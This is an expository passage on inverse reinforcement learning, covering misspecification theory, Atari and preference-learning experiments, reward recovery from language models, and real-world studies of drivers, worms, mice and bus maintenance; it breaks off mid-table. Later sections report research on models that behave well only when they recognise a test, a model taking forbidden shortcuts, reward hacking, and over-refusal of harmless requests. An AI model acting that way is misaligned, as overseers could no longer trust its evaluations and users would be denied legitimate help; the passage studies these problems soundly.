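No model of people is exactly right, so it matters how much error an observer can tolerate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors are harmless with unlimited data. An observer who assumes the demonstrator acts optimally can't tolerate any error, but one who assumes noisy rationality can tolerate quite a lot. As long as the demonstrator takes the best actions most often and every other action occasionally, the inferred reward leads to the correct optimal policy. If the best of three actions is also the most frequent, for example, it doesn't matter whether the demonstrator takes the others 20% and 10% of the time or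 15% each. This guarantee doesn't apply to the short-sighted demonstrator, who usually takes the wrong action.

Ranking all policies correctly requires stronger assumptions than identifying the best one. The demonstrator's mistakes must follow the formula exactly, although the observer can be wrong about β.

Any such guarantee also requires the observer to have exactly the right discount factor and transition probabilities. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected that values close to the right ones would give nearly the right reward, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that even small errors in these values can make the inferred reward very wrong.

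The path to the chest in the previous section shows how. A player can stop, which is worth 0, or take a walk with reward x that leads to a chest with reward y. If the player walks 73% of the time and λ is 1, walking must be better than stopping by 1. The player's discount factor is 0.9, but the observer believes it is 0.88 and looks for rewards that satisfy

x + 0.88y = 1

One solution rewards the walk (x = 89) and penalises the chest (y = −100). It predicts the player's choices perfectly. If an engineer later corrects the discount factor to 0.9, the value of walking becomes 89 − 90 = −1, and a machine that maximises this reward will stop. An error of 0.001 in the discount factor can have the same effect if the rewards are larger, such as 1,799 for the walk and −2,000 for the chest.

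Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in the opposite order. Any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can put the inferred reward at least 0.5 from the true one. Small errors in the observed policy can be just as harmful for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward. At the original fork, a player who takes the coin 50.1% of the time behaves almost identically to one who takes it 49.9% of the time, but the first prefers the coin and the second prefers the key.

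These are worst cases, and they look worse because the measure doesn't account for how much is at stake. Neither player at the fork cares much about the outcome. If no reward on the path can exceed 10, an error of 0.001 in the discount factor changes the value of walking by at most 0.01, so it can reverse only a very weak preference. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards to a set that still includes the true one might make their results less severe.

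Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They agree that a small bias, chosen to do as much harm as possible, can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward, but they give conditions under which that error is at most proportional to the error in the human model. They checked their theory with simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate object that one of these conditions, that a single reward fits best, fails in most real cases, and that nobody has established how often another, a technical condition on the shape of the likelihood, holds. They also object to measuring error by the ordinary distance between two lists of rewards, since this measure puts a tiny reward close to its exact opposite.

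If Hong and colleagues' conditions hold, psychologists who improve models of human behaviour can expect steadily better inferences. Otherwise, a better model might still lead to a terrible inferred reward. The two results differ mostly because they allow different sets of rewards and measure error differently, so we can't use either to estimate the size of the error for a typical person.

### Misread actions, information and plans

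Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans describe more ordinary ways a model can go wrong and group them by what the observer misunderstands.

- **Actions.** Someone attacks an airline pilot, who hits back by reflex. A program that labels the punch as a choice will treat it as evidence of what the pilot values.
- **Information.** Someone walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes they knew this will infer that they wanted a walk.
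- **Long-term plans.** Someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. "This person enjoys boring tasks" predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A more accurate account of the goal could do worse if it gets a few details wrong.

In another simulation, a procrastinator called Alice has nine days to write a paper and does it on the last one. Working lowers her utility by 1, and finishing earns a reward that the observer has to infer. A rational person would write the paper on the first day or never. After Alice had waited six days, an observer that assumed noisy rationality was very confident that she didn't care about the paper. When she finished it, the observer concluded that her behaviour was mostly noise, and its estimate of the reward returned to roughly where it had started.

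A second observer allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to the immediate future, which makes people keep postponing work they want to finish. This observer never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring. Adding one planner to the list was enough to avoid the mistake, but psychologists had already described procrastination, and the observer's programmers could not have included a bias that nobody had thought of.

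### Unknown beliefs

The closed café is an example of a general problem, since people and machines act on what they believe. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied how much an observer can predict without knowing an agent's beliefs. They assume that the agent is perfectly rational, that the observer knows what it is trying to maximise, and that the agent is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer watches it.

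In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B, and tries to help as many patients as possible. From the probabilities they give, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the AI chooses B. Some new patients also take a drug that guarantees good blood pressure, which only 40% of the original patients had. The AI might believe that A would help 20% of these new patients and B 80%, or that A would help 80% and B 40%. Both beliefs fit the original patients' outcomes, but they lead to opposite choices.

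Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. In this example, the observer can rule out A only if two shares of the original patients add up to more than 100%: those who would have good blood pressure and benefit from B, and those who would have good blood pressure and not benefit from A. The shares are 40% and 20%, so the observer can't rule out A. The total could never have exceeded 80%, because so few of the original patients had good blood pressure. Prediction is easier when more of the original cases already match the new situation.

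Unknown beliefs also make it harder to infer goals. If the AI gives the new patients A, an observer might think it has stopped trying to help as many people as possible, when it merely expects A to work better. Bellot and colleagues also show that behaviour can't reveal whether an AI believes its own decisions are fair or harmful.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

Beliefs change with experience, so the same person may behave differently from week to week. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers best. Most IRL methods, however, assume that the demonstrator's policy stays the same.

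Suppose this person watches ten films from each of three genres and nothing but thrillers after that. After 100 films, an observer who assumes fixed tastes and β = 1 will estimate that thrillers are better than each of the other genres by 2.1, the logarithm of 80/10. After 1,000 films the estimate will be 4.6, even though the person's tastes haven't changed.

What an observer can learn depends on how the person learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first consider a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can find this learner's best option by assuming it is whatever the learner chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who follows this rule loses at most 1 more in total than the learner does. But the observer can't learn how good the other options are. Someone who only ever watches thrillers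 may love them and hate everything else, or may like all films equally.

The observer can learn more from someone whose behaviour settles into noisy rationality, because that person still occasionally chooses the other options. The observer can estimate the rewards from how often the person has chosen each option so far. If the person learns fast enough and the observer knows β, the average error of these estimates shrinks towards zero.

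This guarantee applies only if the learner eventually discovers their true rewards. Someone who gives up on documentaries after one dull example never discovers that they would have loved the next one.

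## Experiments where the true reward is known

The engineer Jacob Cannell proposed a test while debating the problem of inferring goals with Paul Christiano on an online forum. A program like DeepMind's Atari player would infer a reward from recordings of expert human play, without receiving the score. Cannell expected this program to outperform one that only copied the recordings, and to do almost as well as one that received the score, because an Atari score depends on simple events on the screen.

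Christiano agreed that this would probably beat copying but doubted that it could lead to perfect play. He argued that, with unlimited data, most existing methods would choose the move the expert made most often in each situation. Such a player would avoid occasional mistakes, since an expert who makes the right move 82% of the time makes it more often than any other, but it would repeat every mistake that experts make regularly. A reward for matching the expert's usual move explains the recordings better than the score does, so a program could infer the score only if it preferred simple rewards strongly enough to dismiss some of the expert's moves as mistakes. Christiano thought this balance between simplicity and fit would be very delicate.

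Researchers have since run many experiments of this kind. Because they know the true reward, they can check both how well the program plays and how closely the inferred reward matches the true one. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other, because potential shaping can change the reward without making the program play worse, and a program with exactly the right reward can still be bad at maximising it.

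### Learning from recorded games

*Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018) came close to Cannell's proposal. It adapted AIRL, one of the adversarial methods, to work from screen images. The learner received eight recorded games played by another program, which had trained on the true score.

In Catcher, a simple game, the player moves a paddle to catch falling blocks, gaining a point for each catch and losing one for each miss. The best versions of the method did about as well as the demonstrator. Enduro, an Atari racing game, was much harder. The demonstrator scored over 400 points, while the basic method scored zero, the same as random play. The improved versions scored some points. They had learned to accelerate and stay on the road but kept hitting other cars.

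One difficulty was the size of the images, since an Atari program typically receives 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers at each step, compared with 376 for a challenging simulated humanoid. With so few demonstrations, the classifier that distinguishes the demonstrator's moves from the learner's can memorise the examples without learning what makes them good. Tucker and colleagues got their biggest improvement by training the classifier on more of the learner's past play. Demonstrations can also conflict. If an expert sometimes dodges an obstacle to the left and sometimes to the right, a learner that values both moves equally may go straight ahead and hit it.

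At the time, the best programs given the game's score outperformed people on 70% of Atari games, so machines were far better at pursuing a known reward than at inferring an unknown one. The experiment measured only how well the learner played Catcher, not how closely its inferred reward matched the game's score.

In the same year, Yusuf Aytar and colleagues at DeepMind had more success with three games in which rewards are rare, including Montezuma's Revenge. For each game, the demonstration was a single YouTube video. Their program first learned to recognise the same situation in different videos of a game. It then received a reward whenever it reached the next in a series of checkpoints along the chosen video, and it outperformed the average human player in all three games. This is an excellent way to learn a difficult route, but a reward for following a video does little to reward finding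 a better one. It resembles the reward for matching an expert's moves that worried Christiano.

T-REX, which Daniel Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses ranked demonstrations to find a reward under which the better demonstrations have higher totals. If three drivers, ranked from worst to best, pass 10, 20 and 30 cars, a reward for passing cars fits the ranking and implies that passing 60 would be better, although none of them did. In Atari games and simulated robot tasks, T-REX often performed more than twice as well as the best demonstration it was given.

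### Choosing between clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that needs no demonstrations. People watched pairs of clips of a program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict these choices, while the program learned to maximise the predicted reward. As the program's behaviour changed, people compared new clips.

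The reward model assumes that people choose between clips in the way that a noisily rational player chooses between moves:

P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards in the two clips. If they are 3 and 1, the formula predicts that the person will choose the first clip 88% of the time. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, which lowers the prediction to 84%.

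The researchers also removed other clues to the goal. If a simulation stops whenever a robot falls over, for example, the program can learn that falling matters, so they took out such endings. In Atari games they didn't signal the loss of a life, as had been done for DeepMind's 2015 agent.

Christiano and colleagues trained programs on eight simulated robot tasks. With 700 human comparisons, the programs did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons generated automatically from the true reward, they did slightly better than those trained on the true reward itself. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward later.

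Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons. In Q\*bert, the program never got past the first level, perhaps because very short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, it beat the same learning algorithm trained on the score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. The score rose only when the program overtook one, which rarely happened by chance.

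People can also use comparisons to teach behaviour that has no score and can be judged only by watching it. In less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned from 900 comparisons to do backflips and land upright.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined the two approaches. Their program first imitated an expert's recorded games, then improved using a reward model trained on up to 6,800 comparisons. The researchers blacked out the on-screen score so that the program couldn't read it, whereas viewers of the Frostbite video presumably could. The program beat pure imitation in seven of nine Atari games and outperformed people in two, Pong and Enduro. In most runs, though, a separate program with access to the score made the comparisons, more consistently than a person would have.

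The demonstrations helped most in games with rare rewards. With comparisons alone, the program made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge, because a choice between two clips provides little information if nothing useful happens in either. A single recorded game was typically enough to improve performance.

Trusting an expert too much can hurt a program's performance. In some runs, the researchers automatically labelled clips of a human expert's play as better than clips of the program's early play. This helped in the games with rare rewards, but it lowered the program's score in Breakout. A good Breakout player knocks a hole through one side of the wall so that the ball can bounce around behind it, but the expert in the recordings did not do this.

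### Comparing the reward with the score

Ibarz and colleagues also checked the reward models directly by plotting the predicted reward against the true score for many stretches of play. If the two differed only in scale and by a constant, all the points would lie on a straight line. In Enduro, the points came close to a straight line. In Q\*bert, the predictions of the model trained on human comparisons didn't reliably differ between covering one tile and covering two in a short clip, but they followed the score well over 1,000 steps.

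In Montezuma's Revenge, the model trained on human comparisons failed, partly because the game is very sensitive to mistakes in the comparisons. People also marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalise death. By the researchers' measure these ratings were errors, but they may have reflected the game's goal better than the score does.

A reward model can also match the true score in familiar situations but fail in new ones. To test this, the researchers took the reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and used them to train new programs from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new programs found loopholes in the reward models, and the true score collapsed as the predicted reward rose. The researchers saw no lasting reward hacking when the comparisons continued throughout training, since new comparisons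 could correct the model once the program began to exploit a loophole.

Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar in Pong. A reward model trained only on early clips sometimes learned that losing a point is bad without learning that winning one is good, and the program then kept the ball in play in endlessly repeating rallies. Inverse reinforcement learning could have the same problem, because it usually works from a fixed set of demonstrations, with no further human feedback to correct the learner when it exploits an error in the inferred reward.

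In *Basis for Intentions*, Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022) measured both how well the learner played and how accurately it inferred the reward. Their method, BASIS, first trains an agent on several tasks with known rewards in the same environment, and learns which features those rewards depend on. Given demonstrations of a new goal, it starts from these features and mainly has to infer how much the demonstrator values each one. In a fruit-picking game, each training task rewarded one kind of fruit. The new demonstrator had an 80% preference for red fruit, a 20% preference for orange and none for green.

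BASIS inferred rewards accurately from fewer than 100 demonstrations. In the fruit-picking game, its error after 100 was lower than that of rival methods after 1,000, and in a simulation of motorway driving its error settled after one demonstration. Learning to play well took more demonstrations. After 10,000 in the fruit-picking game, BASIS still earned 15 less than the demonstrator's total of 40.

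BASIS learned from the practice tasks which goals were likely. People also have expectations about likely goals when they watch a stranger. The practice helps only if the designers choose tasks related to the demonstrator's goal. Practice at picking fruit would help little if the demonstrator wanted to visit every square.

Abdulhai and colleagues measured reward error as the average squared difference between the inferred and true rewards. Potential shaping can make this difference large even when the method has inferred the right goal.

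Since 2025, some robotics researchers have trained reward models on video and written instructions. ReWiND, a 2025 method by Jiahui Zhang and colleagues, learns to estimate how far a robot has got with a task described in words. The demonstrations contain only successes, so the researchers also play parts of them backwards, which looks like a robot undoing its work. The learned reward helped robots learn new tasks without new demonstrations, in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. The main test was how well the robot did the task, as in many of the Atari trials. In the recent ARC-AGI-3 games, models have no demonstrator to watch and have to find the goal by playing.

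### What human players want

The demonstrator in the Enduro experiment had trained only to maximise the score. Human players may have other aims, such as seeing what is in the next room. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) tested whether the score or some form of curiosity better predicts how closely a program's play resembles a person's.

The researchers recorded up to seven programs in each of three Atari games and a tree-chopping task in Minecraft, making 26 pairs of program and game. Some of the programs had trained on the score, some on curiosity and some on both, while others pressed random buttons or did nothing. The researchers measured each program's similarity to human play by the overlap between the screens it reached and the screens people reached. They also calculated three measures that don't depend on the score.

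| Measure | Correlation with similarity to human play | Correlation with game score |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of screens seen (input entropy) | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Amount learned about how the game works (information gain) | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Game score | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Influence over what happens next (empowerment) | 0.66 | 0.41 |

The two measures closest to curiosity predicted similarity to human play better than the score did. An observer of human play might therefore infer a reward more like curiosity than the score. A program that maximised that reward might explore every room without finishing the game. This would count as a failure in Cannell's experiment, even if the observer had correctly inferred what the players wanted.

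The evidence is only suggestive, because the sample of 26 is small and the measure of similarity is crude. Matusch and colleagues shrank each screen to 8 × 8 pixels in four shades of grey, and they did not compare the players' actions. A program that sees many different screens is also more likely to come across the ones that people saw, which may explain part of the high correlation for variety.

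### An unbroken vase

An observer can sometimes infer people's preferences without watching them, because people change the places they live in. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) gives the example of a robot that enters Alice's room and is told to go to a purple door. Its reward depends only on reaching the door, so it would knock over a vase that stands on the shortest route. But Alice has walked around the room for a long time, and if she didn't care about the vase, she would probably have broken it by now.

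Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times. If she didn't care about the vase, she would have taken the route through it half the time, and it would have had a 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, chance of surviving. If she did care, she would have avoided it on 99% of crossings, and it would have had a 90% chance. An unbroken vase is therefore about 900 times as likely if she cares. A vase in a far corner would be much weaker evidence, because even someone who didn't care about it would seldom go near it.

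Shah and Krasheninnikov's algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, makes this calculation for small grid worlds. It assumes that a noisily rational person has been acting for a known number of steps, and looks for the reward that makes the present state most likely:

P(state | reward) = sum of P(path | reward) over every path that ends in that state

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning uses a path that the observer has seen. This algorithm has to consider every path that Alice might have taken.

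The algorithm can also infer goals that take effort to achieve. A full basket of apples beside a tree suggests that Alice wants apples, because someone had to pick them. Dust on the vase is very weak evidence about her goals, since it would settle there whatever she wanted.

The robot then has to combine the inferred reward with its orders. Shah and Krasheninnikov add the two, with a weight that the designer chooses. This can cause trouble when Alice wants something to change. If her room is untidy, the algorithm will not infer that she values tidiness, even if she has just told the robot to tidy up. They would prefer the robot to ask her when the two rewards conflict.

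The tests used small worlds in which the robot knew the effect of every action. A real house has too many possible states to list, and a robot can't learn how a house works from a single look at it.

### Recovering a language model's reward

Researchers can also compare an inferred reward with a known one in language models, which developers often train with a reward model. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained several models to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. They tried to recover this reward from pairs of short continuations of the same prompt, one written by the model before this training and one after.

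Their method, a form of Bayesian IRL, produces a range of plausible rewards. The inferred reward gave the trained model's text a higher score than the original model's in 75% of pairs for a version of Llama with about 1 billion parameters, and in 77% for a version with 8 billion. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a reward for helpfulness, the figure was about 73% for both versions. Guessing would give 50%, but even the true reward might not reach 100%, because training doesn't improve every text.

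The other test comes closer to a direct comparison with the true reward. The inferred reward was higher for a harmless text than for a toxic one in about 83% of pairs with the smaller model and 92% with the larger.

The researchers also trained the original model on the inferred reward. They had split the data into five rounds and updated the range of plausible rewards after each. The reward from the first round led to reward hacking, with the model avoiding toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, the model wrote fluent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward.

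Accuracy on the pairs might not have revealed this problem. In a separate comparison, a reward inferred in a single round was right in 76.0% of pairs and one inferred in five rounds was right in 75.2%, but the range of plausible rewards was much narrower after five rounds. Bou and colleagues used fairly small models and a simple reward, a weighted sum of text features.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, report higher accuracy for five known reward models. Their method relies on the fact that developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In theory, training then changes the probability of each response as follows:

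P(after) = P(before) × exp(R/λ) / Z

R is the reward for the response, λ is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If λ is 1, and training raises one response from 10% to 20% and lowers another from 40% to 20%, the first response's reward must be log 4, or about 1.4, higher than the second's.

Inferring the reward a language model was trained on is easier than inferring the scoring of the nine-square game. A whole response counts as one move, so an observer can't confuse its reward with rewards that come later. The observer can also see how the model behaved before it was trained on the reward. In theory, the observer can then work out everything about the reward except its scale and a constant for each prompt. There are too many possible responses to list, so Beigi and colleagues trained a neural network to pick out the trained model's response from a set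 that also contained four from the original model.

The inferred and true rewards ranked responses similarly, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When two responses were compared, both rewards scored the same one higher in 83.8% to 87.8% of cases. The top tenths of responses under each reward, where reward hacking is most likely, overlapped by about 90%.

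The researchers also checked behaviour by retraining the original model on the inferred reward. GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to those of the model trained on the true reward 45.8% to 49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean that the two were equally good. In another comparison, a model that simply imitated the trained model's answers was preferred only 38.5% of the time. Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, reached 49.6%, slightly better than the inferred reward. An engineer who only wants to reproduce the behaviour could therefore skip inferring the reward.

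The advantage of a separate reward is that people can inspect it. Beigi and colleagues split theirs into features and found some that rewarded padding and repetition, and others that rewarded stock refusal phrases. When they penalised the features linked to refusal, the model refused 8.2% of harmless requests, down from 23.4%. To find such features, they typically needed 100 to 500 examples of the problem, so the method is less useful for kinds of reward hacking that nobody has noticed yet.

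### Models that recognise a test

These experiments assume that a model's answers reflect the same reward whether or not someone is testing it. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers cases where this assumption fails. Suppose one model is always honest and another is honest only when it recognises a test. They give the same answers in every test, so no amount of test data can distinguish them, and any reward that explains one model's test answers also explains the other's.

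The argument applies whenever a model's behaviour depends on a clue that is more common in tests than elsewhere, even if the dependence is an accident of training. The second model doesn't have to recognise tests perfectly or intend to deceive people. Bad behaviour in a test is still informative, but good behaviour supports only the conclusion that the model behaves well under those conditions.

To show that such models are possible, Santos-Grueiro trained a small version of Llama to comply with instructions when the prompt made it obvious that the model was being evaluated. The model complied less reliably when the prompt only implied this. Ordinary training on examples was enough to produce this behaviour, but the result is little evidence of how common the behaviour is in models that nobody has trained to have it.

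There is some evidence that mentioning the test in the prompt changes a leading model's behaviour, since doing so cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of forbidden shortcuts from 34% to 7%. An observer who assumed noisy rationality with β = 1 would infer from the first figure that the model's reward for avoiding the shortcut is 0.7 higher than for taking it, and from the second that it is 2.6 higher.

A model can also mislead an observer without recognising a test. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in a grid world. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, the model always fetched it. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. In another version, one of two equally short routes passed over a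 useless key, and the model collected it 67% of the time. If the model would otherwise have chosen the two routes equally often, an observer who assumed β = 1 would infer a reward of 0.7 for the key.

The instructions gave the key no value, so the model may have been distracted by an object that usually matters in games. Arghal and colleagues argue that observers need to examine a model's internal activity as well as its moves. The researchers recovered a rough map of the grid from that activity, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. If a model goes the wrong way, such a map can help show whether it was lost or was heading for something other than the goal.

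## Inferring goals from behaviour in the real world

Researchers can compare an inferred reward with the true one in a grid world, where they wrote the reward themselves, but not when they study taxi drivers or mice. In those studies, they usually infer a reward from part of the recorded behaviour and test how well it predicts the rest (the held-out data).

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues developed the maximum-entropy method to model drivers' choice of route. They used GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, recorded over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles of driving. They divided the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% of them for being too short, too noisy or too circular. They used a fifth of the rest for learning and kept 7,403 trips for testing.

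Each state was one of more than 300,000 road segments. The reward was a weighted sum of 22 features, such as miles of motorway and the number of sharp left turns, with the same weights for all 25 drivers. The algorithm also received each trip's destination, so it had to infer only what the drivers cared about on the way.

| Method | Average share of route predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted |
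|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, judged by road speeds | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Largest margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noisily rational choice of each move | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

On average, the predicted routes matched 78.8% of the distance drivers travelled, which Rawat and Rust inaccurately describe as predicting nearly 80% of paths correctly. Only about half the trips came close to a full match. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route gives an average match of 72.4%, so the inferred reward improved the prediction by about six percentage points.

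The weights are easy to interpret when converted into time. For example, each extra road segment put drivers off a route as much as 1.4 extra seconds of driving did, which made routes with many short streets less attractive.

The same reward can also help infer an unknown destination, by the kind of inverse planning that Baker and colleagues tested in mazes. In one example, a taxi had driven west, a very inefficient route to three of its five possible destinations. The choice between the other two depended mainly on the prior.

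### Google Maps

The largest published real-world study of IRL is *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), in which Barnes, Abueg and colleagues learned from 110 million trips on a road network with about 200 million states. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the driver's whole route. Google's existing method, which chose the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, was correct on 42.8% of trips worldwide. The inferred reward was correct on 49.6%. The difference is about seven percentage points; the 15.9% improvement the study reports is relative to the old figure.

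In route planning, learning a reward has a practical advantage over learning a policy, because a policy needs a different set of moves for every destination, while a reward needs only one number for each turn from one road segment to the next. Google can calculate these numbers in advance, then use a fast search algorithm to find the best route when someone asks for directions.

The researchers compared several kinds of reward in nine cities, which shows where the improvement came from.

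| Reward | Whole driving routes predicted |
|---|---|
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Inferred weighted sum of road features | 45.5% |
| Inferred neural network | 46.3% |
| Separate inferred number for every road segment | 49.3% |
| Neural network and separate numbers together | 50.3% |

Most of the gain came from giving each road segment its own reward. This is useful for recommending routes, but we learn little from it about what drivers want in general, and nothing about new roads. Some of these rewards don't describe preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, which was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the algorithm gave it a large positive reward to cancel the mistake.

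The trips also came from people using the app for navigation, so their routes presumably reflect its suggestions as well as their own preferences. When drivers follow those suggestions, the app's old method looks more accurate. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that don't match what users want, because the demonstrations are imperfect.

Their best algorithm assumes that drivers consider every possible route for the next ten steps and only the best route beyond that. The researchers suggest that people may plan this way. But the algorithm predicted only 0.2 percentage points more routes than the next-best IRL method, which is weak evidence about how people plan.

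### Worms and mice

Biologists have used IRL to study animals, whose behaviour is often the only evidence of what they want. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues, 2018) studied *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. Worms raised at 20°C with plenty of food later seek out that temperature, while worms starved at 20°C avoid it. Biologists already knew this, but they didn't know how the worms steer towards or away from that temperature.

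The researchers tracked worms for an hour on plates that were warmer at one end. A worm can't know its position on the plate, so they defined its state as the temperature and how fast the temperature was changing. They also assumed that a worm tends to keep moving as it is, and that changing course has a cost. This leads to

P(next state) ∝ P(next state if the worm just carries on) × exp(value of next state)

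If carrying on would make two states equally likely, the worm is 2.7 times as likely to enter the one whose value is higher by 1.

For well-fed worms, the inferred value was highest at a steady 20°C. Below 20°C it was higher when the worm was getting warmer, and above 20°C when it was getting cooler. For starved worms, the value was lower at 20°C than at nearby temperatures, and the rate of temperature change did not affect how they escaped.

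The model predicted held-out movements of fed worms significantly better when it included the rate of temperature change. A pair of neurons called AFD was already known to sense this rate. In worms without these neurons, the inferred value no longer depended on the rate, and the worms headed for the cold. Removing another type of temperature-sensing neuron had little effect. These results support the inferred strategy much more strongly than prediction alone would. The method could not explain the worms' sharp turns, but these made up little of the data.

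Mice are harder to study because their goals change. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, analysed recordings of ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours in a dark maze with 127 positions. One position supplied water, but at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had no reason to stay. A single fixed reward can't represent this change in goals, so the researchers inferred several and trained a neural network to estimate which one the mouse was pursuing at each step.

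With one reward, the average log-likelihood on held-out data was −0.871, equivalent to a probability of about 42% for the mouse's actual move. Three rewards raised this to 52% and six to 59%. Sheng and colleagues chose three, which they named "water", "home" and "explore", partly because these were easy to interpret, although more rewards gave better predictions. The network also receives the mouse's current move as an input, so some of the improvement may come from selecting a goal that fits the move it was given.

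The researchers chose the names themselves. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) found a similar pattern in the same maze, with mice leaving the water and returning to the entrance, but labelled it "tired" instead of "home". The mice may have wanted to rest or felt safer there, and both explanations predict the same behaviour.

Brain measurements can provide an independent check on inferred rewards. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from the behaviour of mice exploring an arena that contained no food or water, then compared them with measured levels of dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. The correlation was around 0.3, so the inferred rewards accounted for about 9% of the variation in dopamine. Even a perfect inference might not match dopamine levels much better, because dopamine is thought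 to signal how far a reward differs from what the animal expected.

### When to replace a bus engine

Economists inferred rewards from behaviour long before computer scientists named the problem, and the engineer Rudolf Kálmán studied a version of it in 1964. In 1987 John Rust, who later co-wrote the 2026 review with Rawat, published a study of Harold Zurcher, the head of maintenance for the city buses in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, Zurcher decided whether to replace each bus's engine. A new engine is expensive, but an old one needs more repairs and may break down with passengers on board. Rust had about ten years of records and wanted to infer how Zurcher weighed these considerations.

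The state in Rust's model is x, the mileage since the last replacement. The rewards for the two actions are

keep: −c(x) + ε₁

replace: −RC − c(0) + ε₂

where c(x) is the cost of running an engine with that mileage for a month, including the annoyance of stranded passengers, and RC is the cost of replacing it. The terms ε₁ and ε₂ stand for whatever Zurcher knew that month and Rust didn't, such as a strange noise or a mechanic with nothing to do. Under a convenient assumption about how these hidden terms vary, the probability of replacement is

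P(replace | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(Q(x, keep) − Q(x, replace)))

This is the formula for a noisily rational demonstrator with two actions. Rust's algorithm searched for the costs with the same inner and outer loops that IRL algorithms later used.

Suppose Zurcher replaced 5% of engines each month at a certain mileage. Keeping the engine must then have been better than replacing it by log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9 units. The size of a unit depends on how much the hidden terms vary, so an economist needs a known price to convert units into dollars. If the estimated replacement cost is 10 units and the actual cost is $8,000, each unit is worth $800.

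The similarity to maximum causal entropy extends beyond the formula. Suppose keeping and replacing are each worth 0 before the hidden terms are added. Zurcher sees those terms and chooses the better action, which gives him log 2, or about 0.69, on average. In the maximum-entropy model nothing is hidden, but the player receives a bonus for choosing unpredictably. For an even choice between two actions, that bonus is also log 2. Rawat and Rust show that the two amounts are always equal, although they see no clear economic reason why people should value unpredictability for its own sake.

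Economists often fix one action's reward by convention, as Lee and colleagues did for readers who gave up a story. Without such a convention, Rust would have had two unknown rewards at each mileage but only one observation, the share of engines replaced. Another solution is to assume a simple formula for the costs with only a few unknown numbers, as Rust did.

The convention affects only some predictions. If the city offered a subsidy worth 1 unit for each new engine, every reward that fits Zurcher's choices would give the same prediction of his response, provided the model of how he chooses is right. Those rewards could give different predictions for an engine that wears out more slowly, because the same mileage would then have different consequences for the future.

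### A toll that nobody has paid

To set a subsidy or a toll in real money, a planner also has to know how much people care about money. Suppose a planner wants to charge £4 for using a motorway that has always been free. The motorway is ten minutes faster than the old road, and fuel costs 20p per minute on either road, so the motorway also saves £2 in fuel. While it was free, 88% of drivers used it. If they are noisily rational with β = 1, the motorway's reward must be 2 higher than the old road's.

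| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
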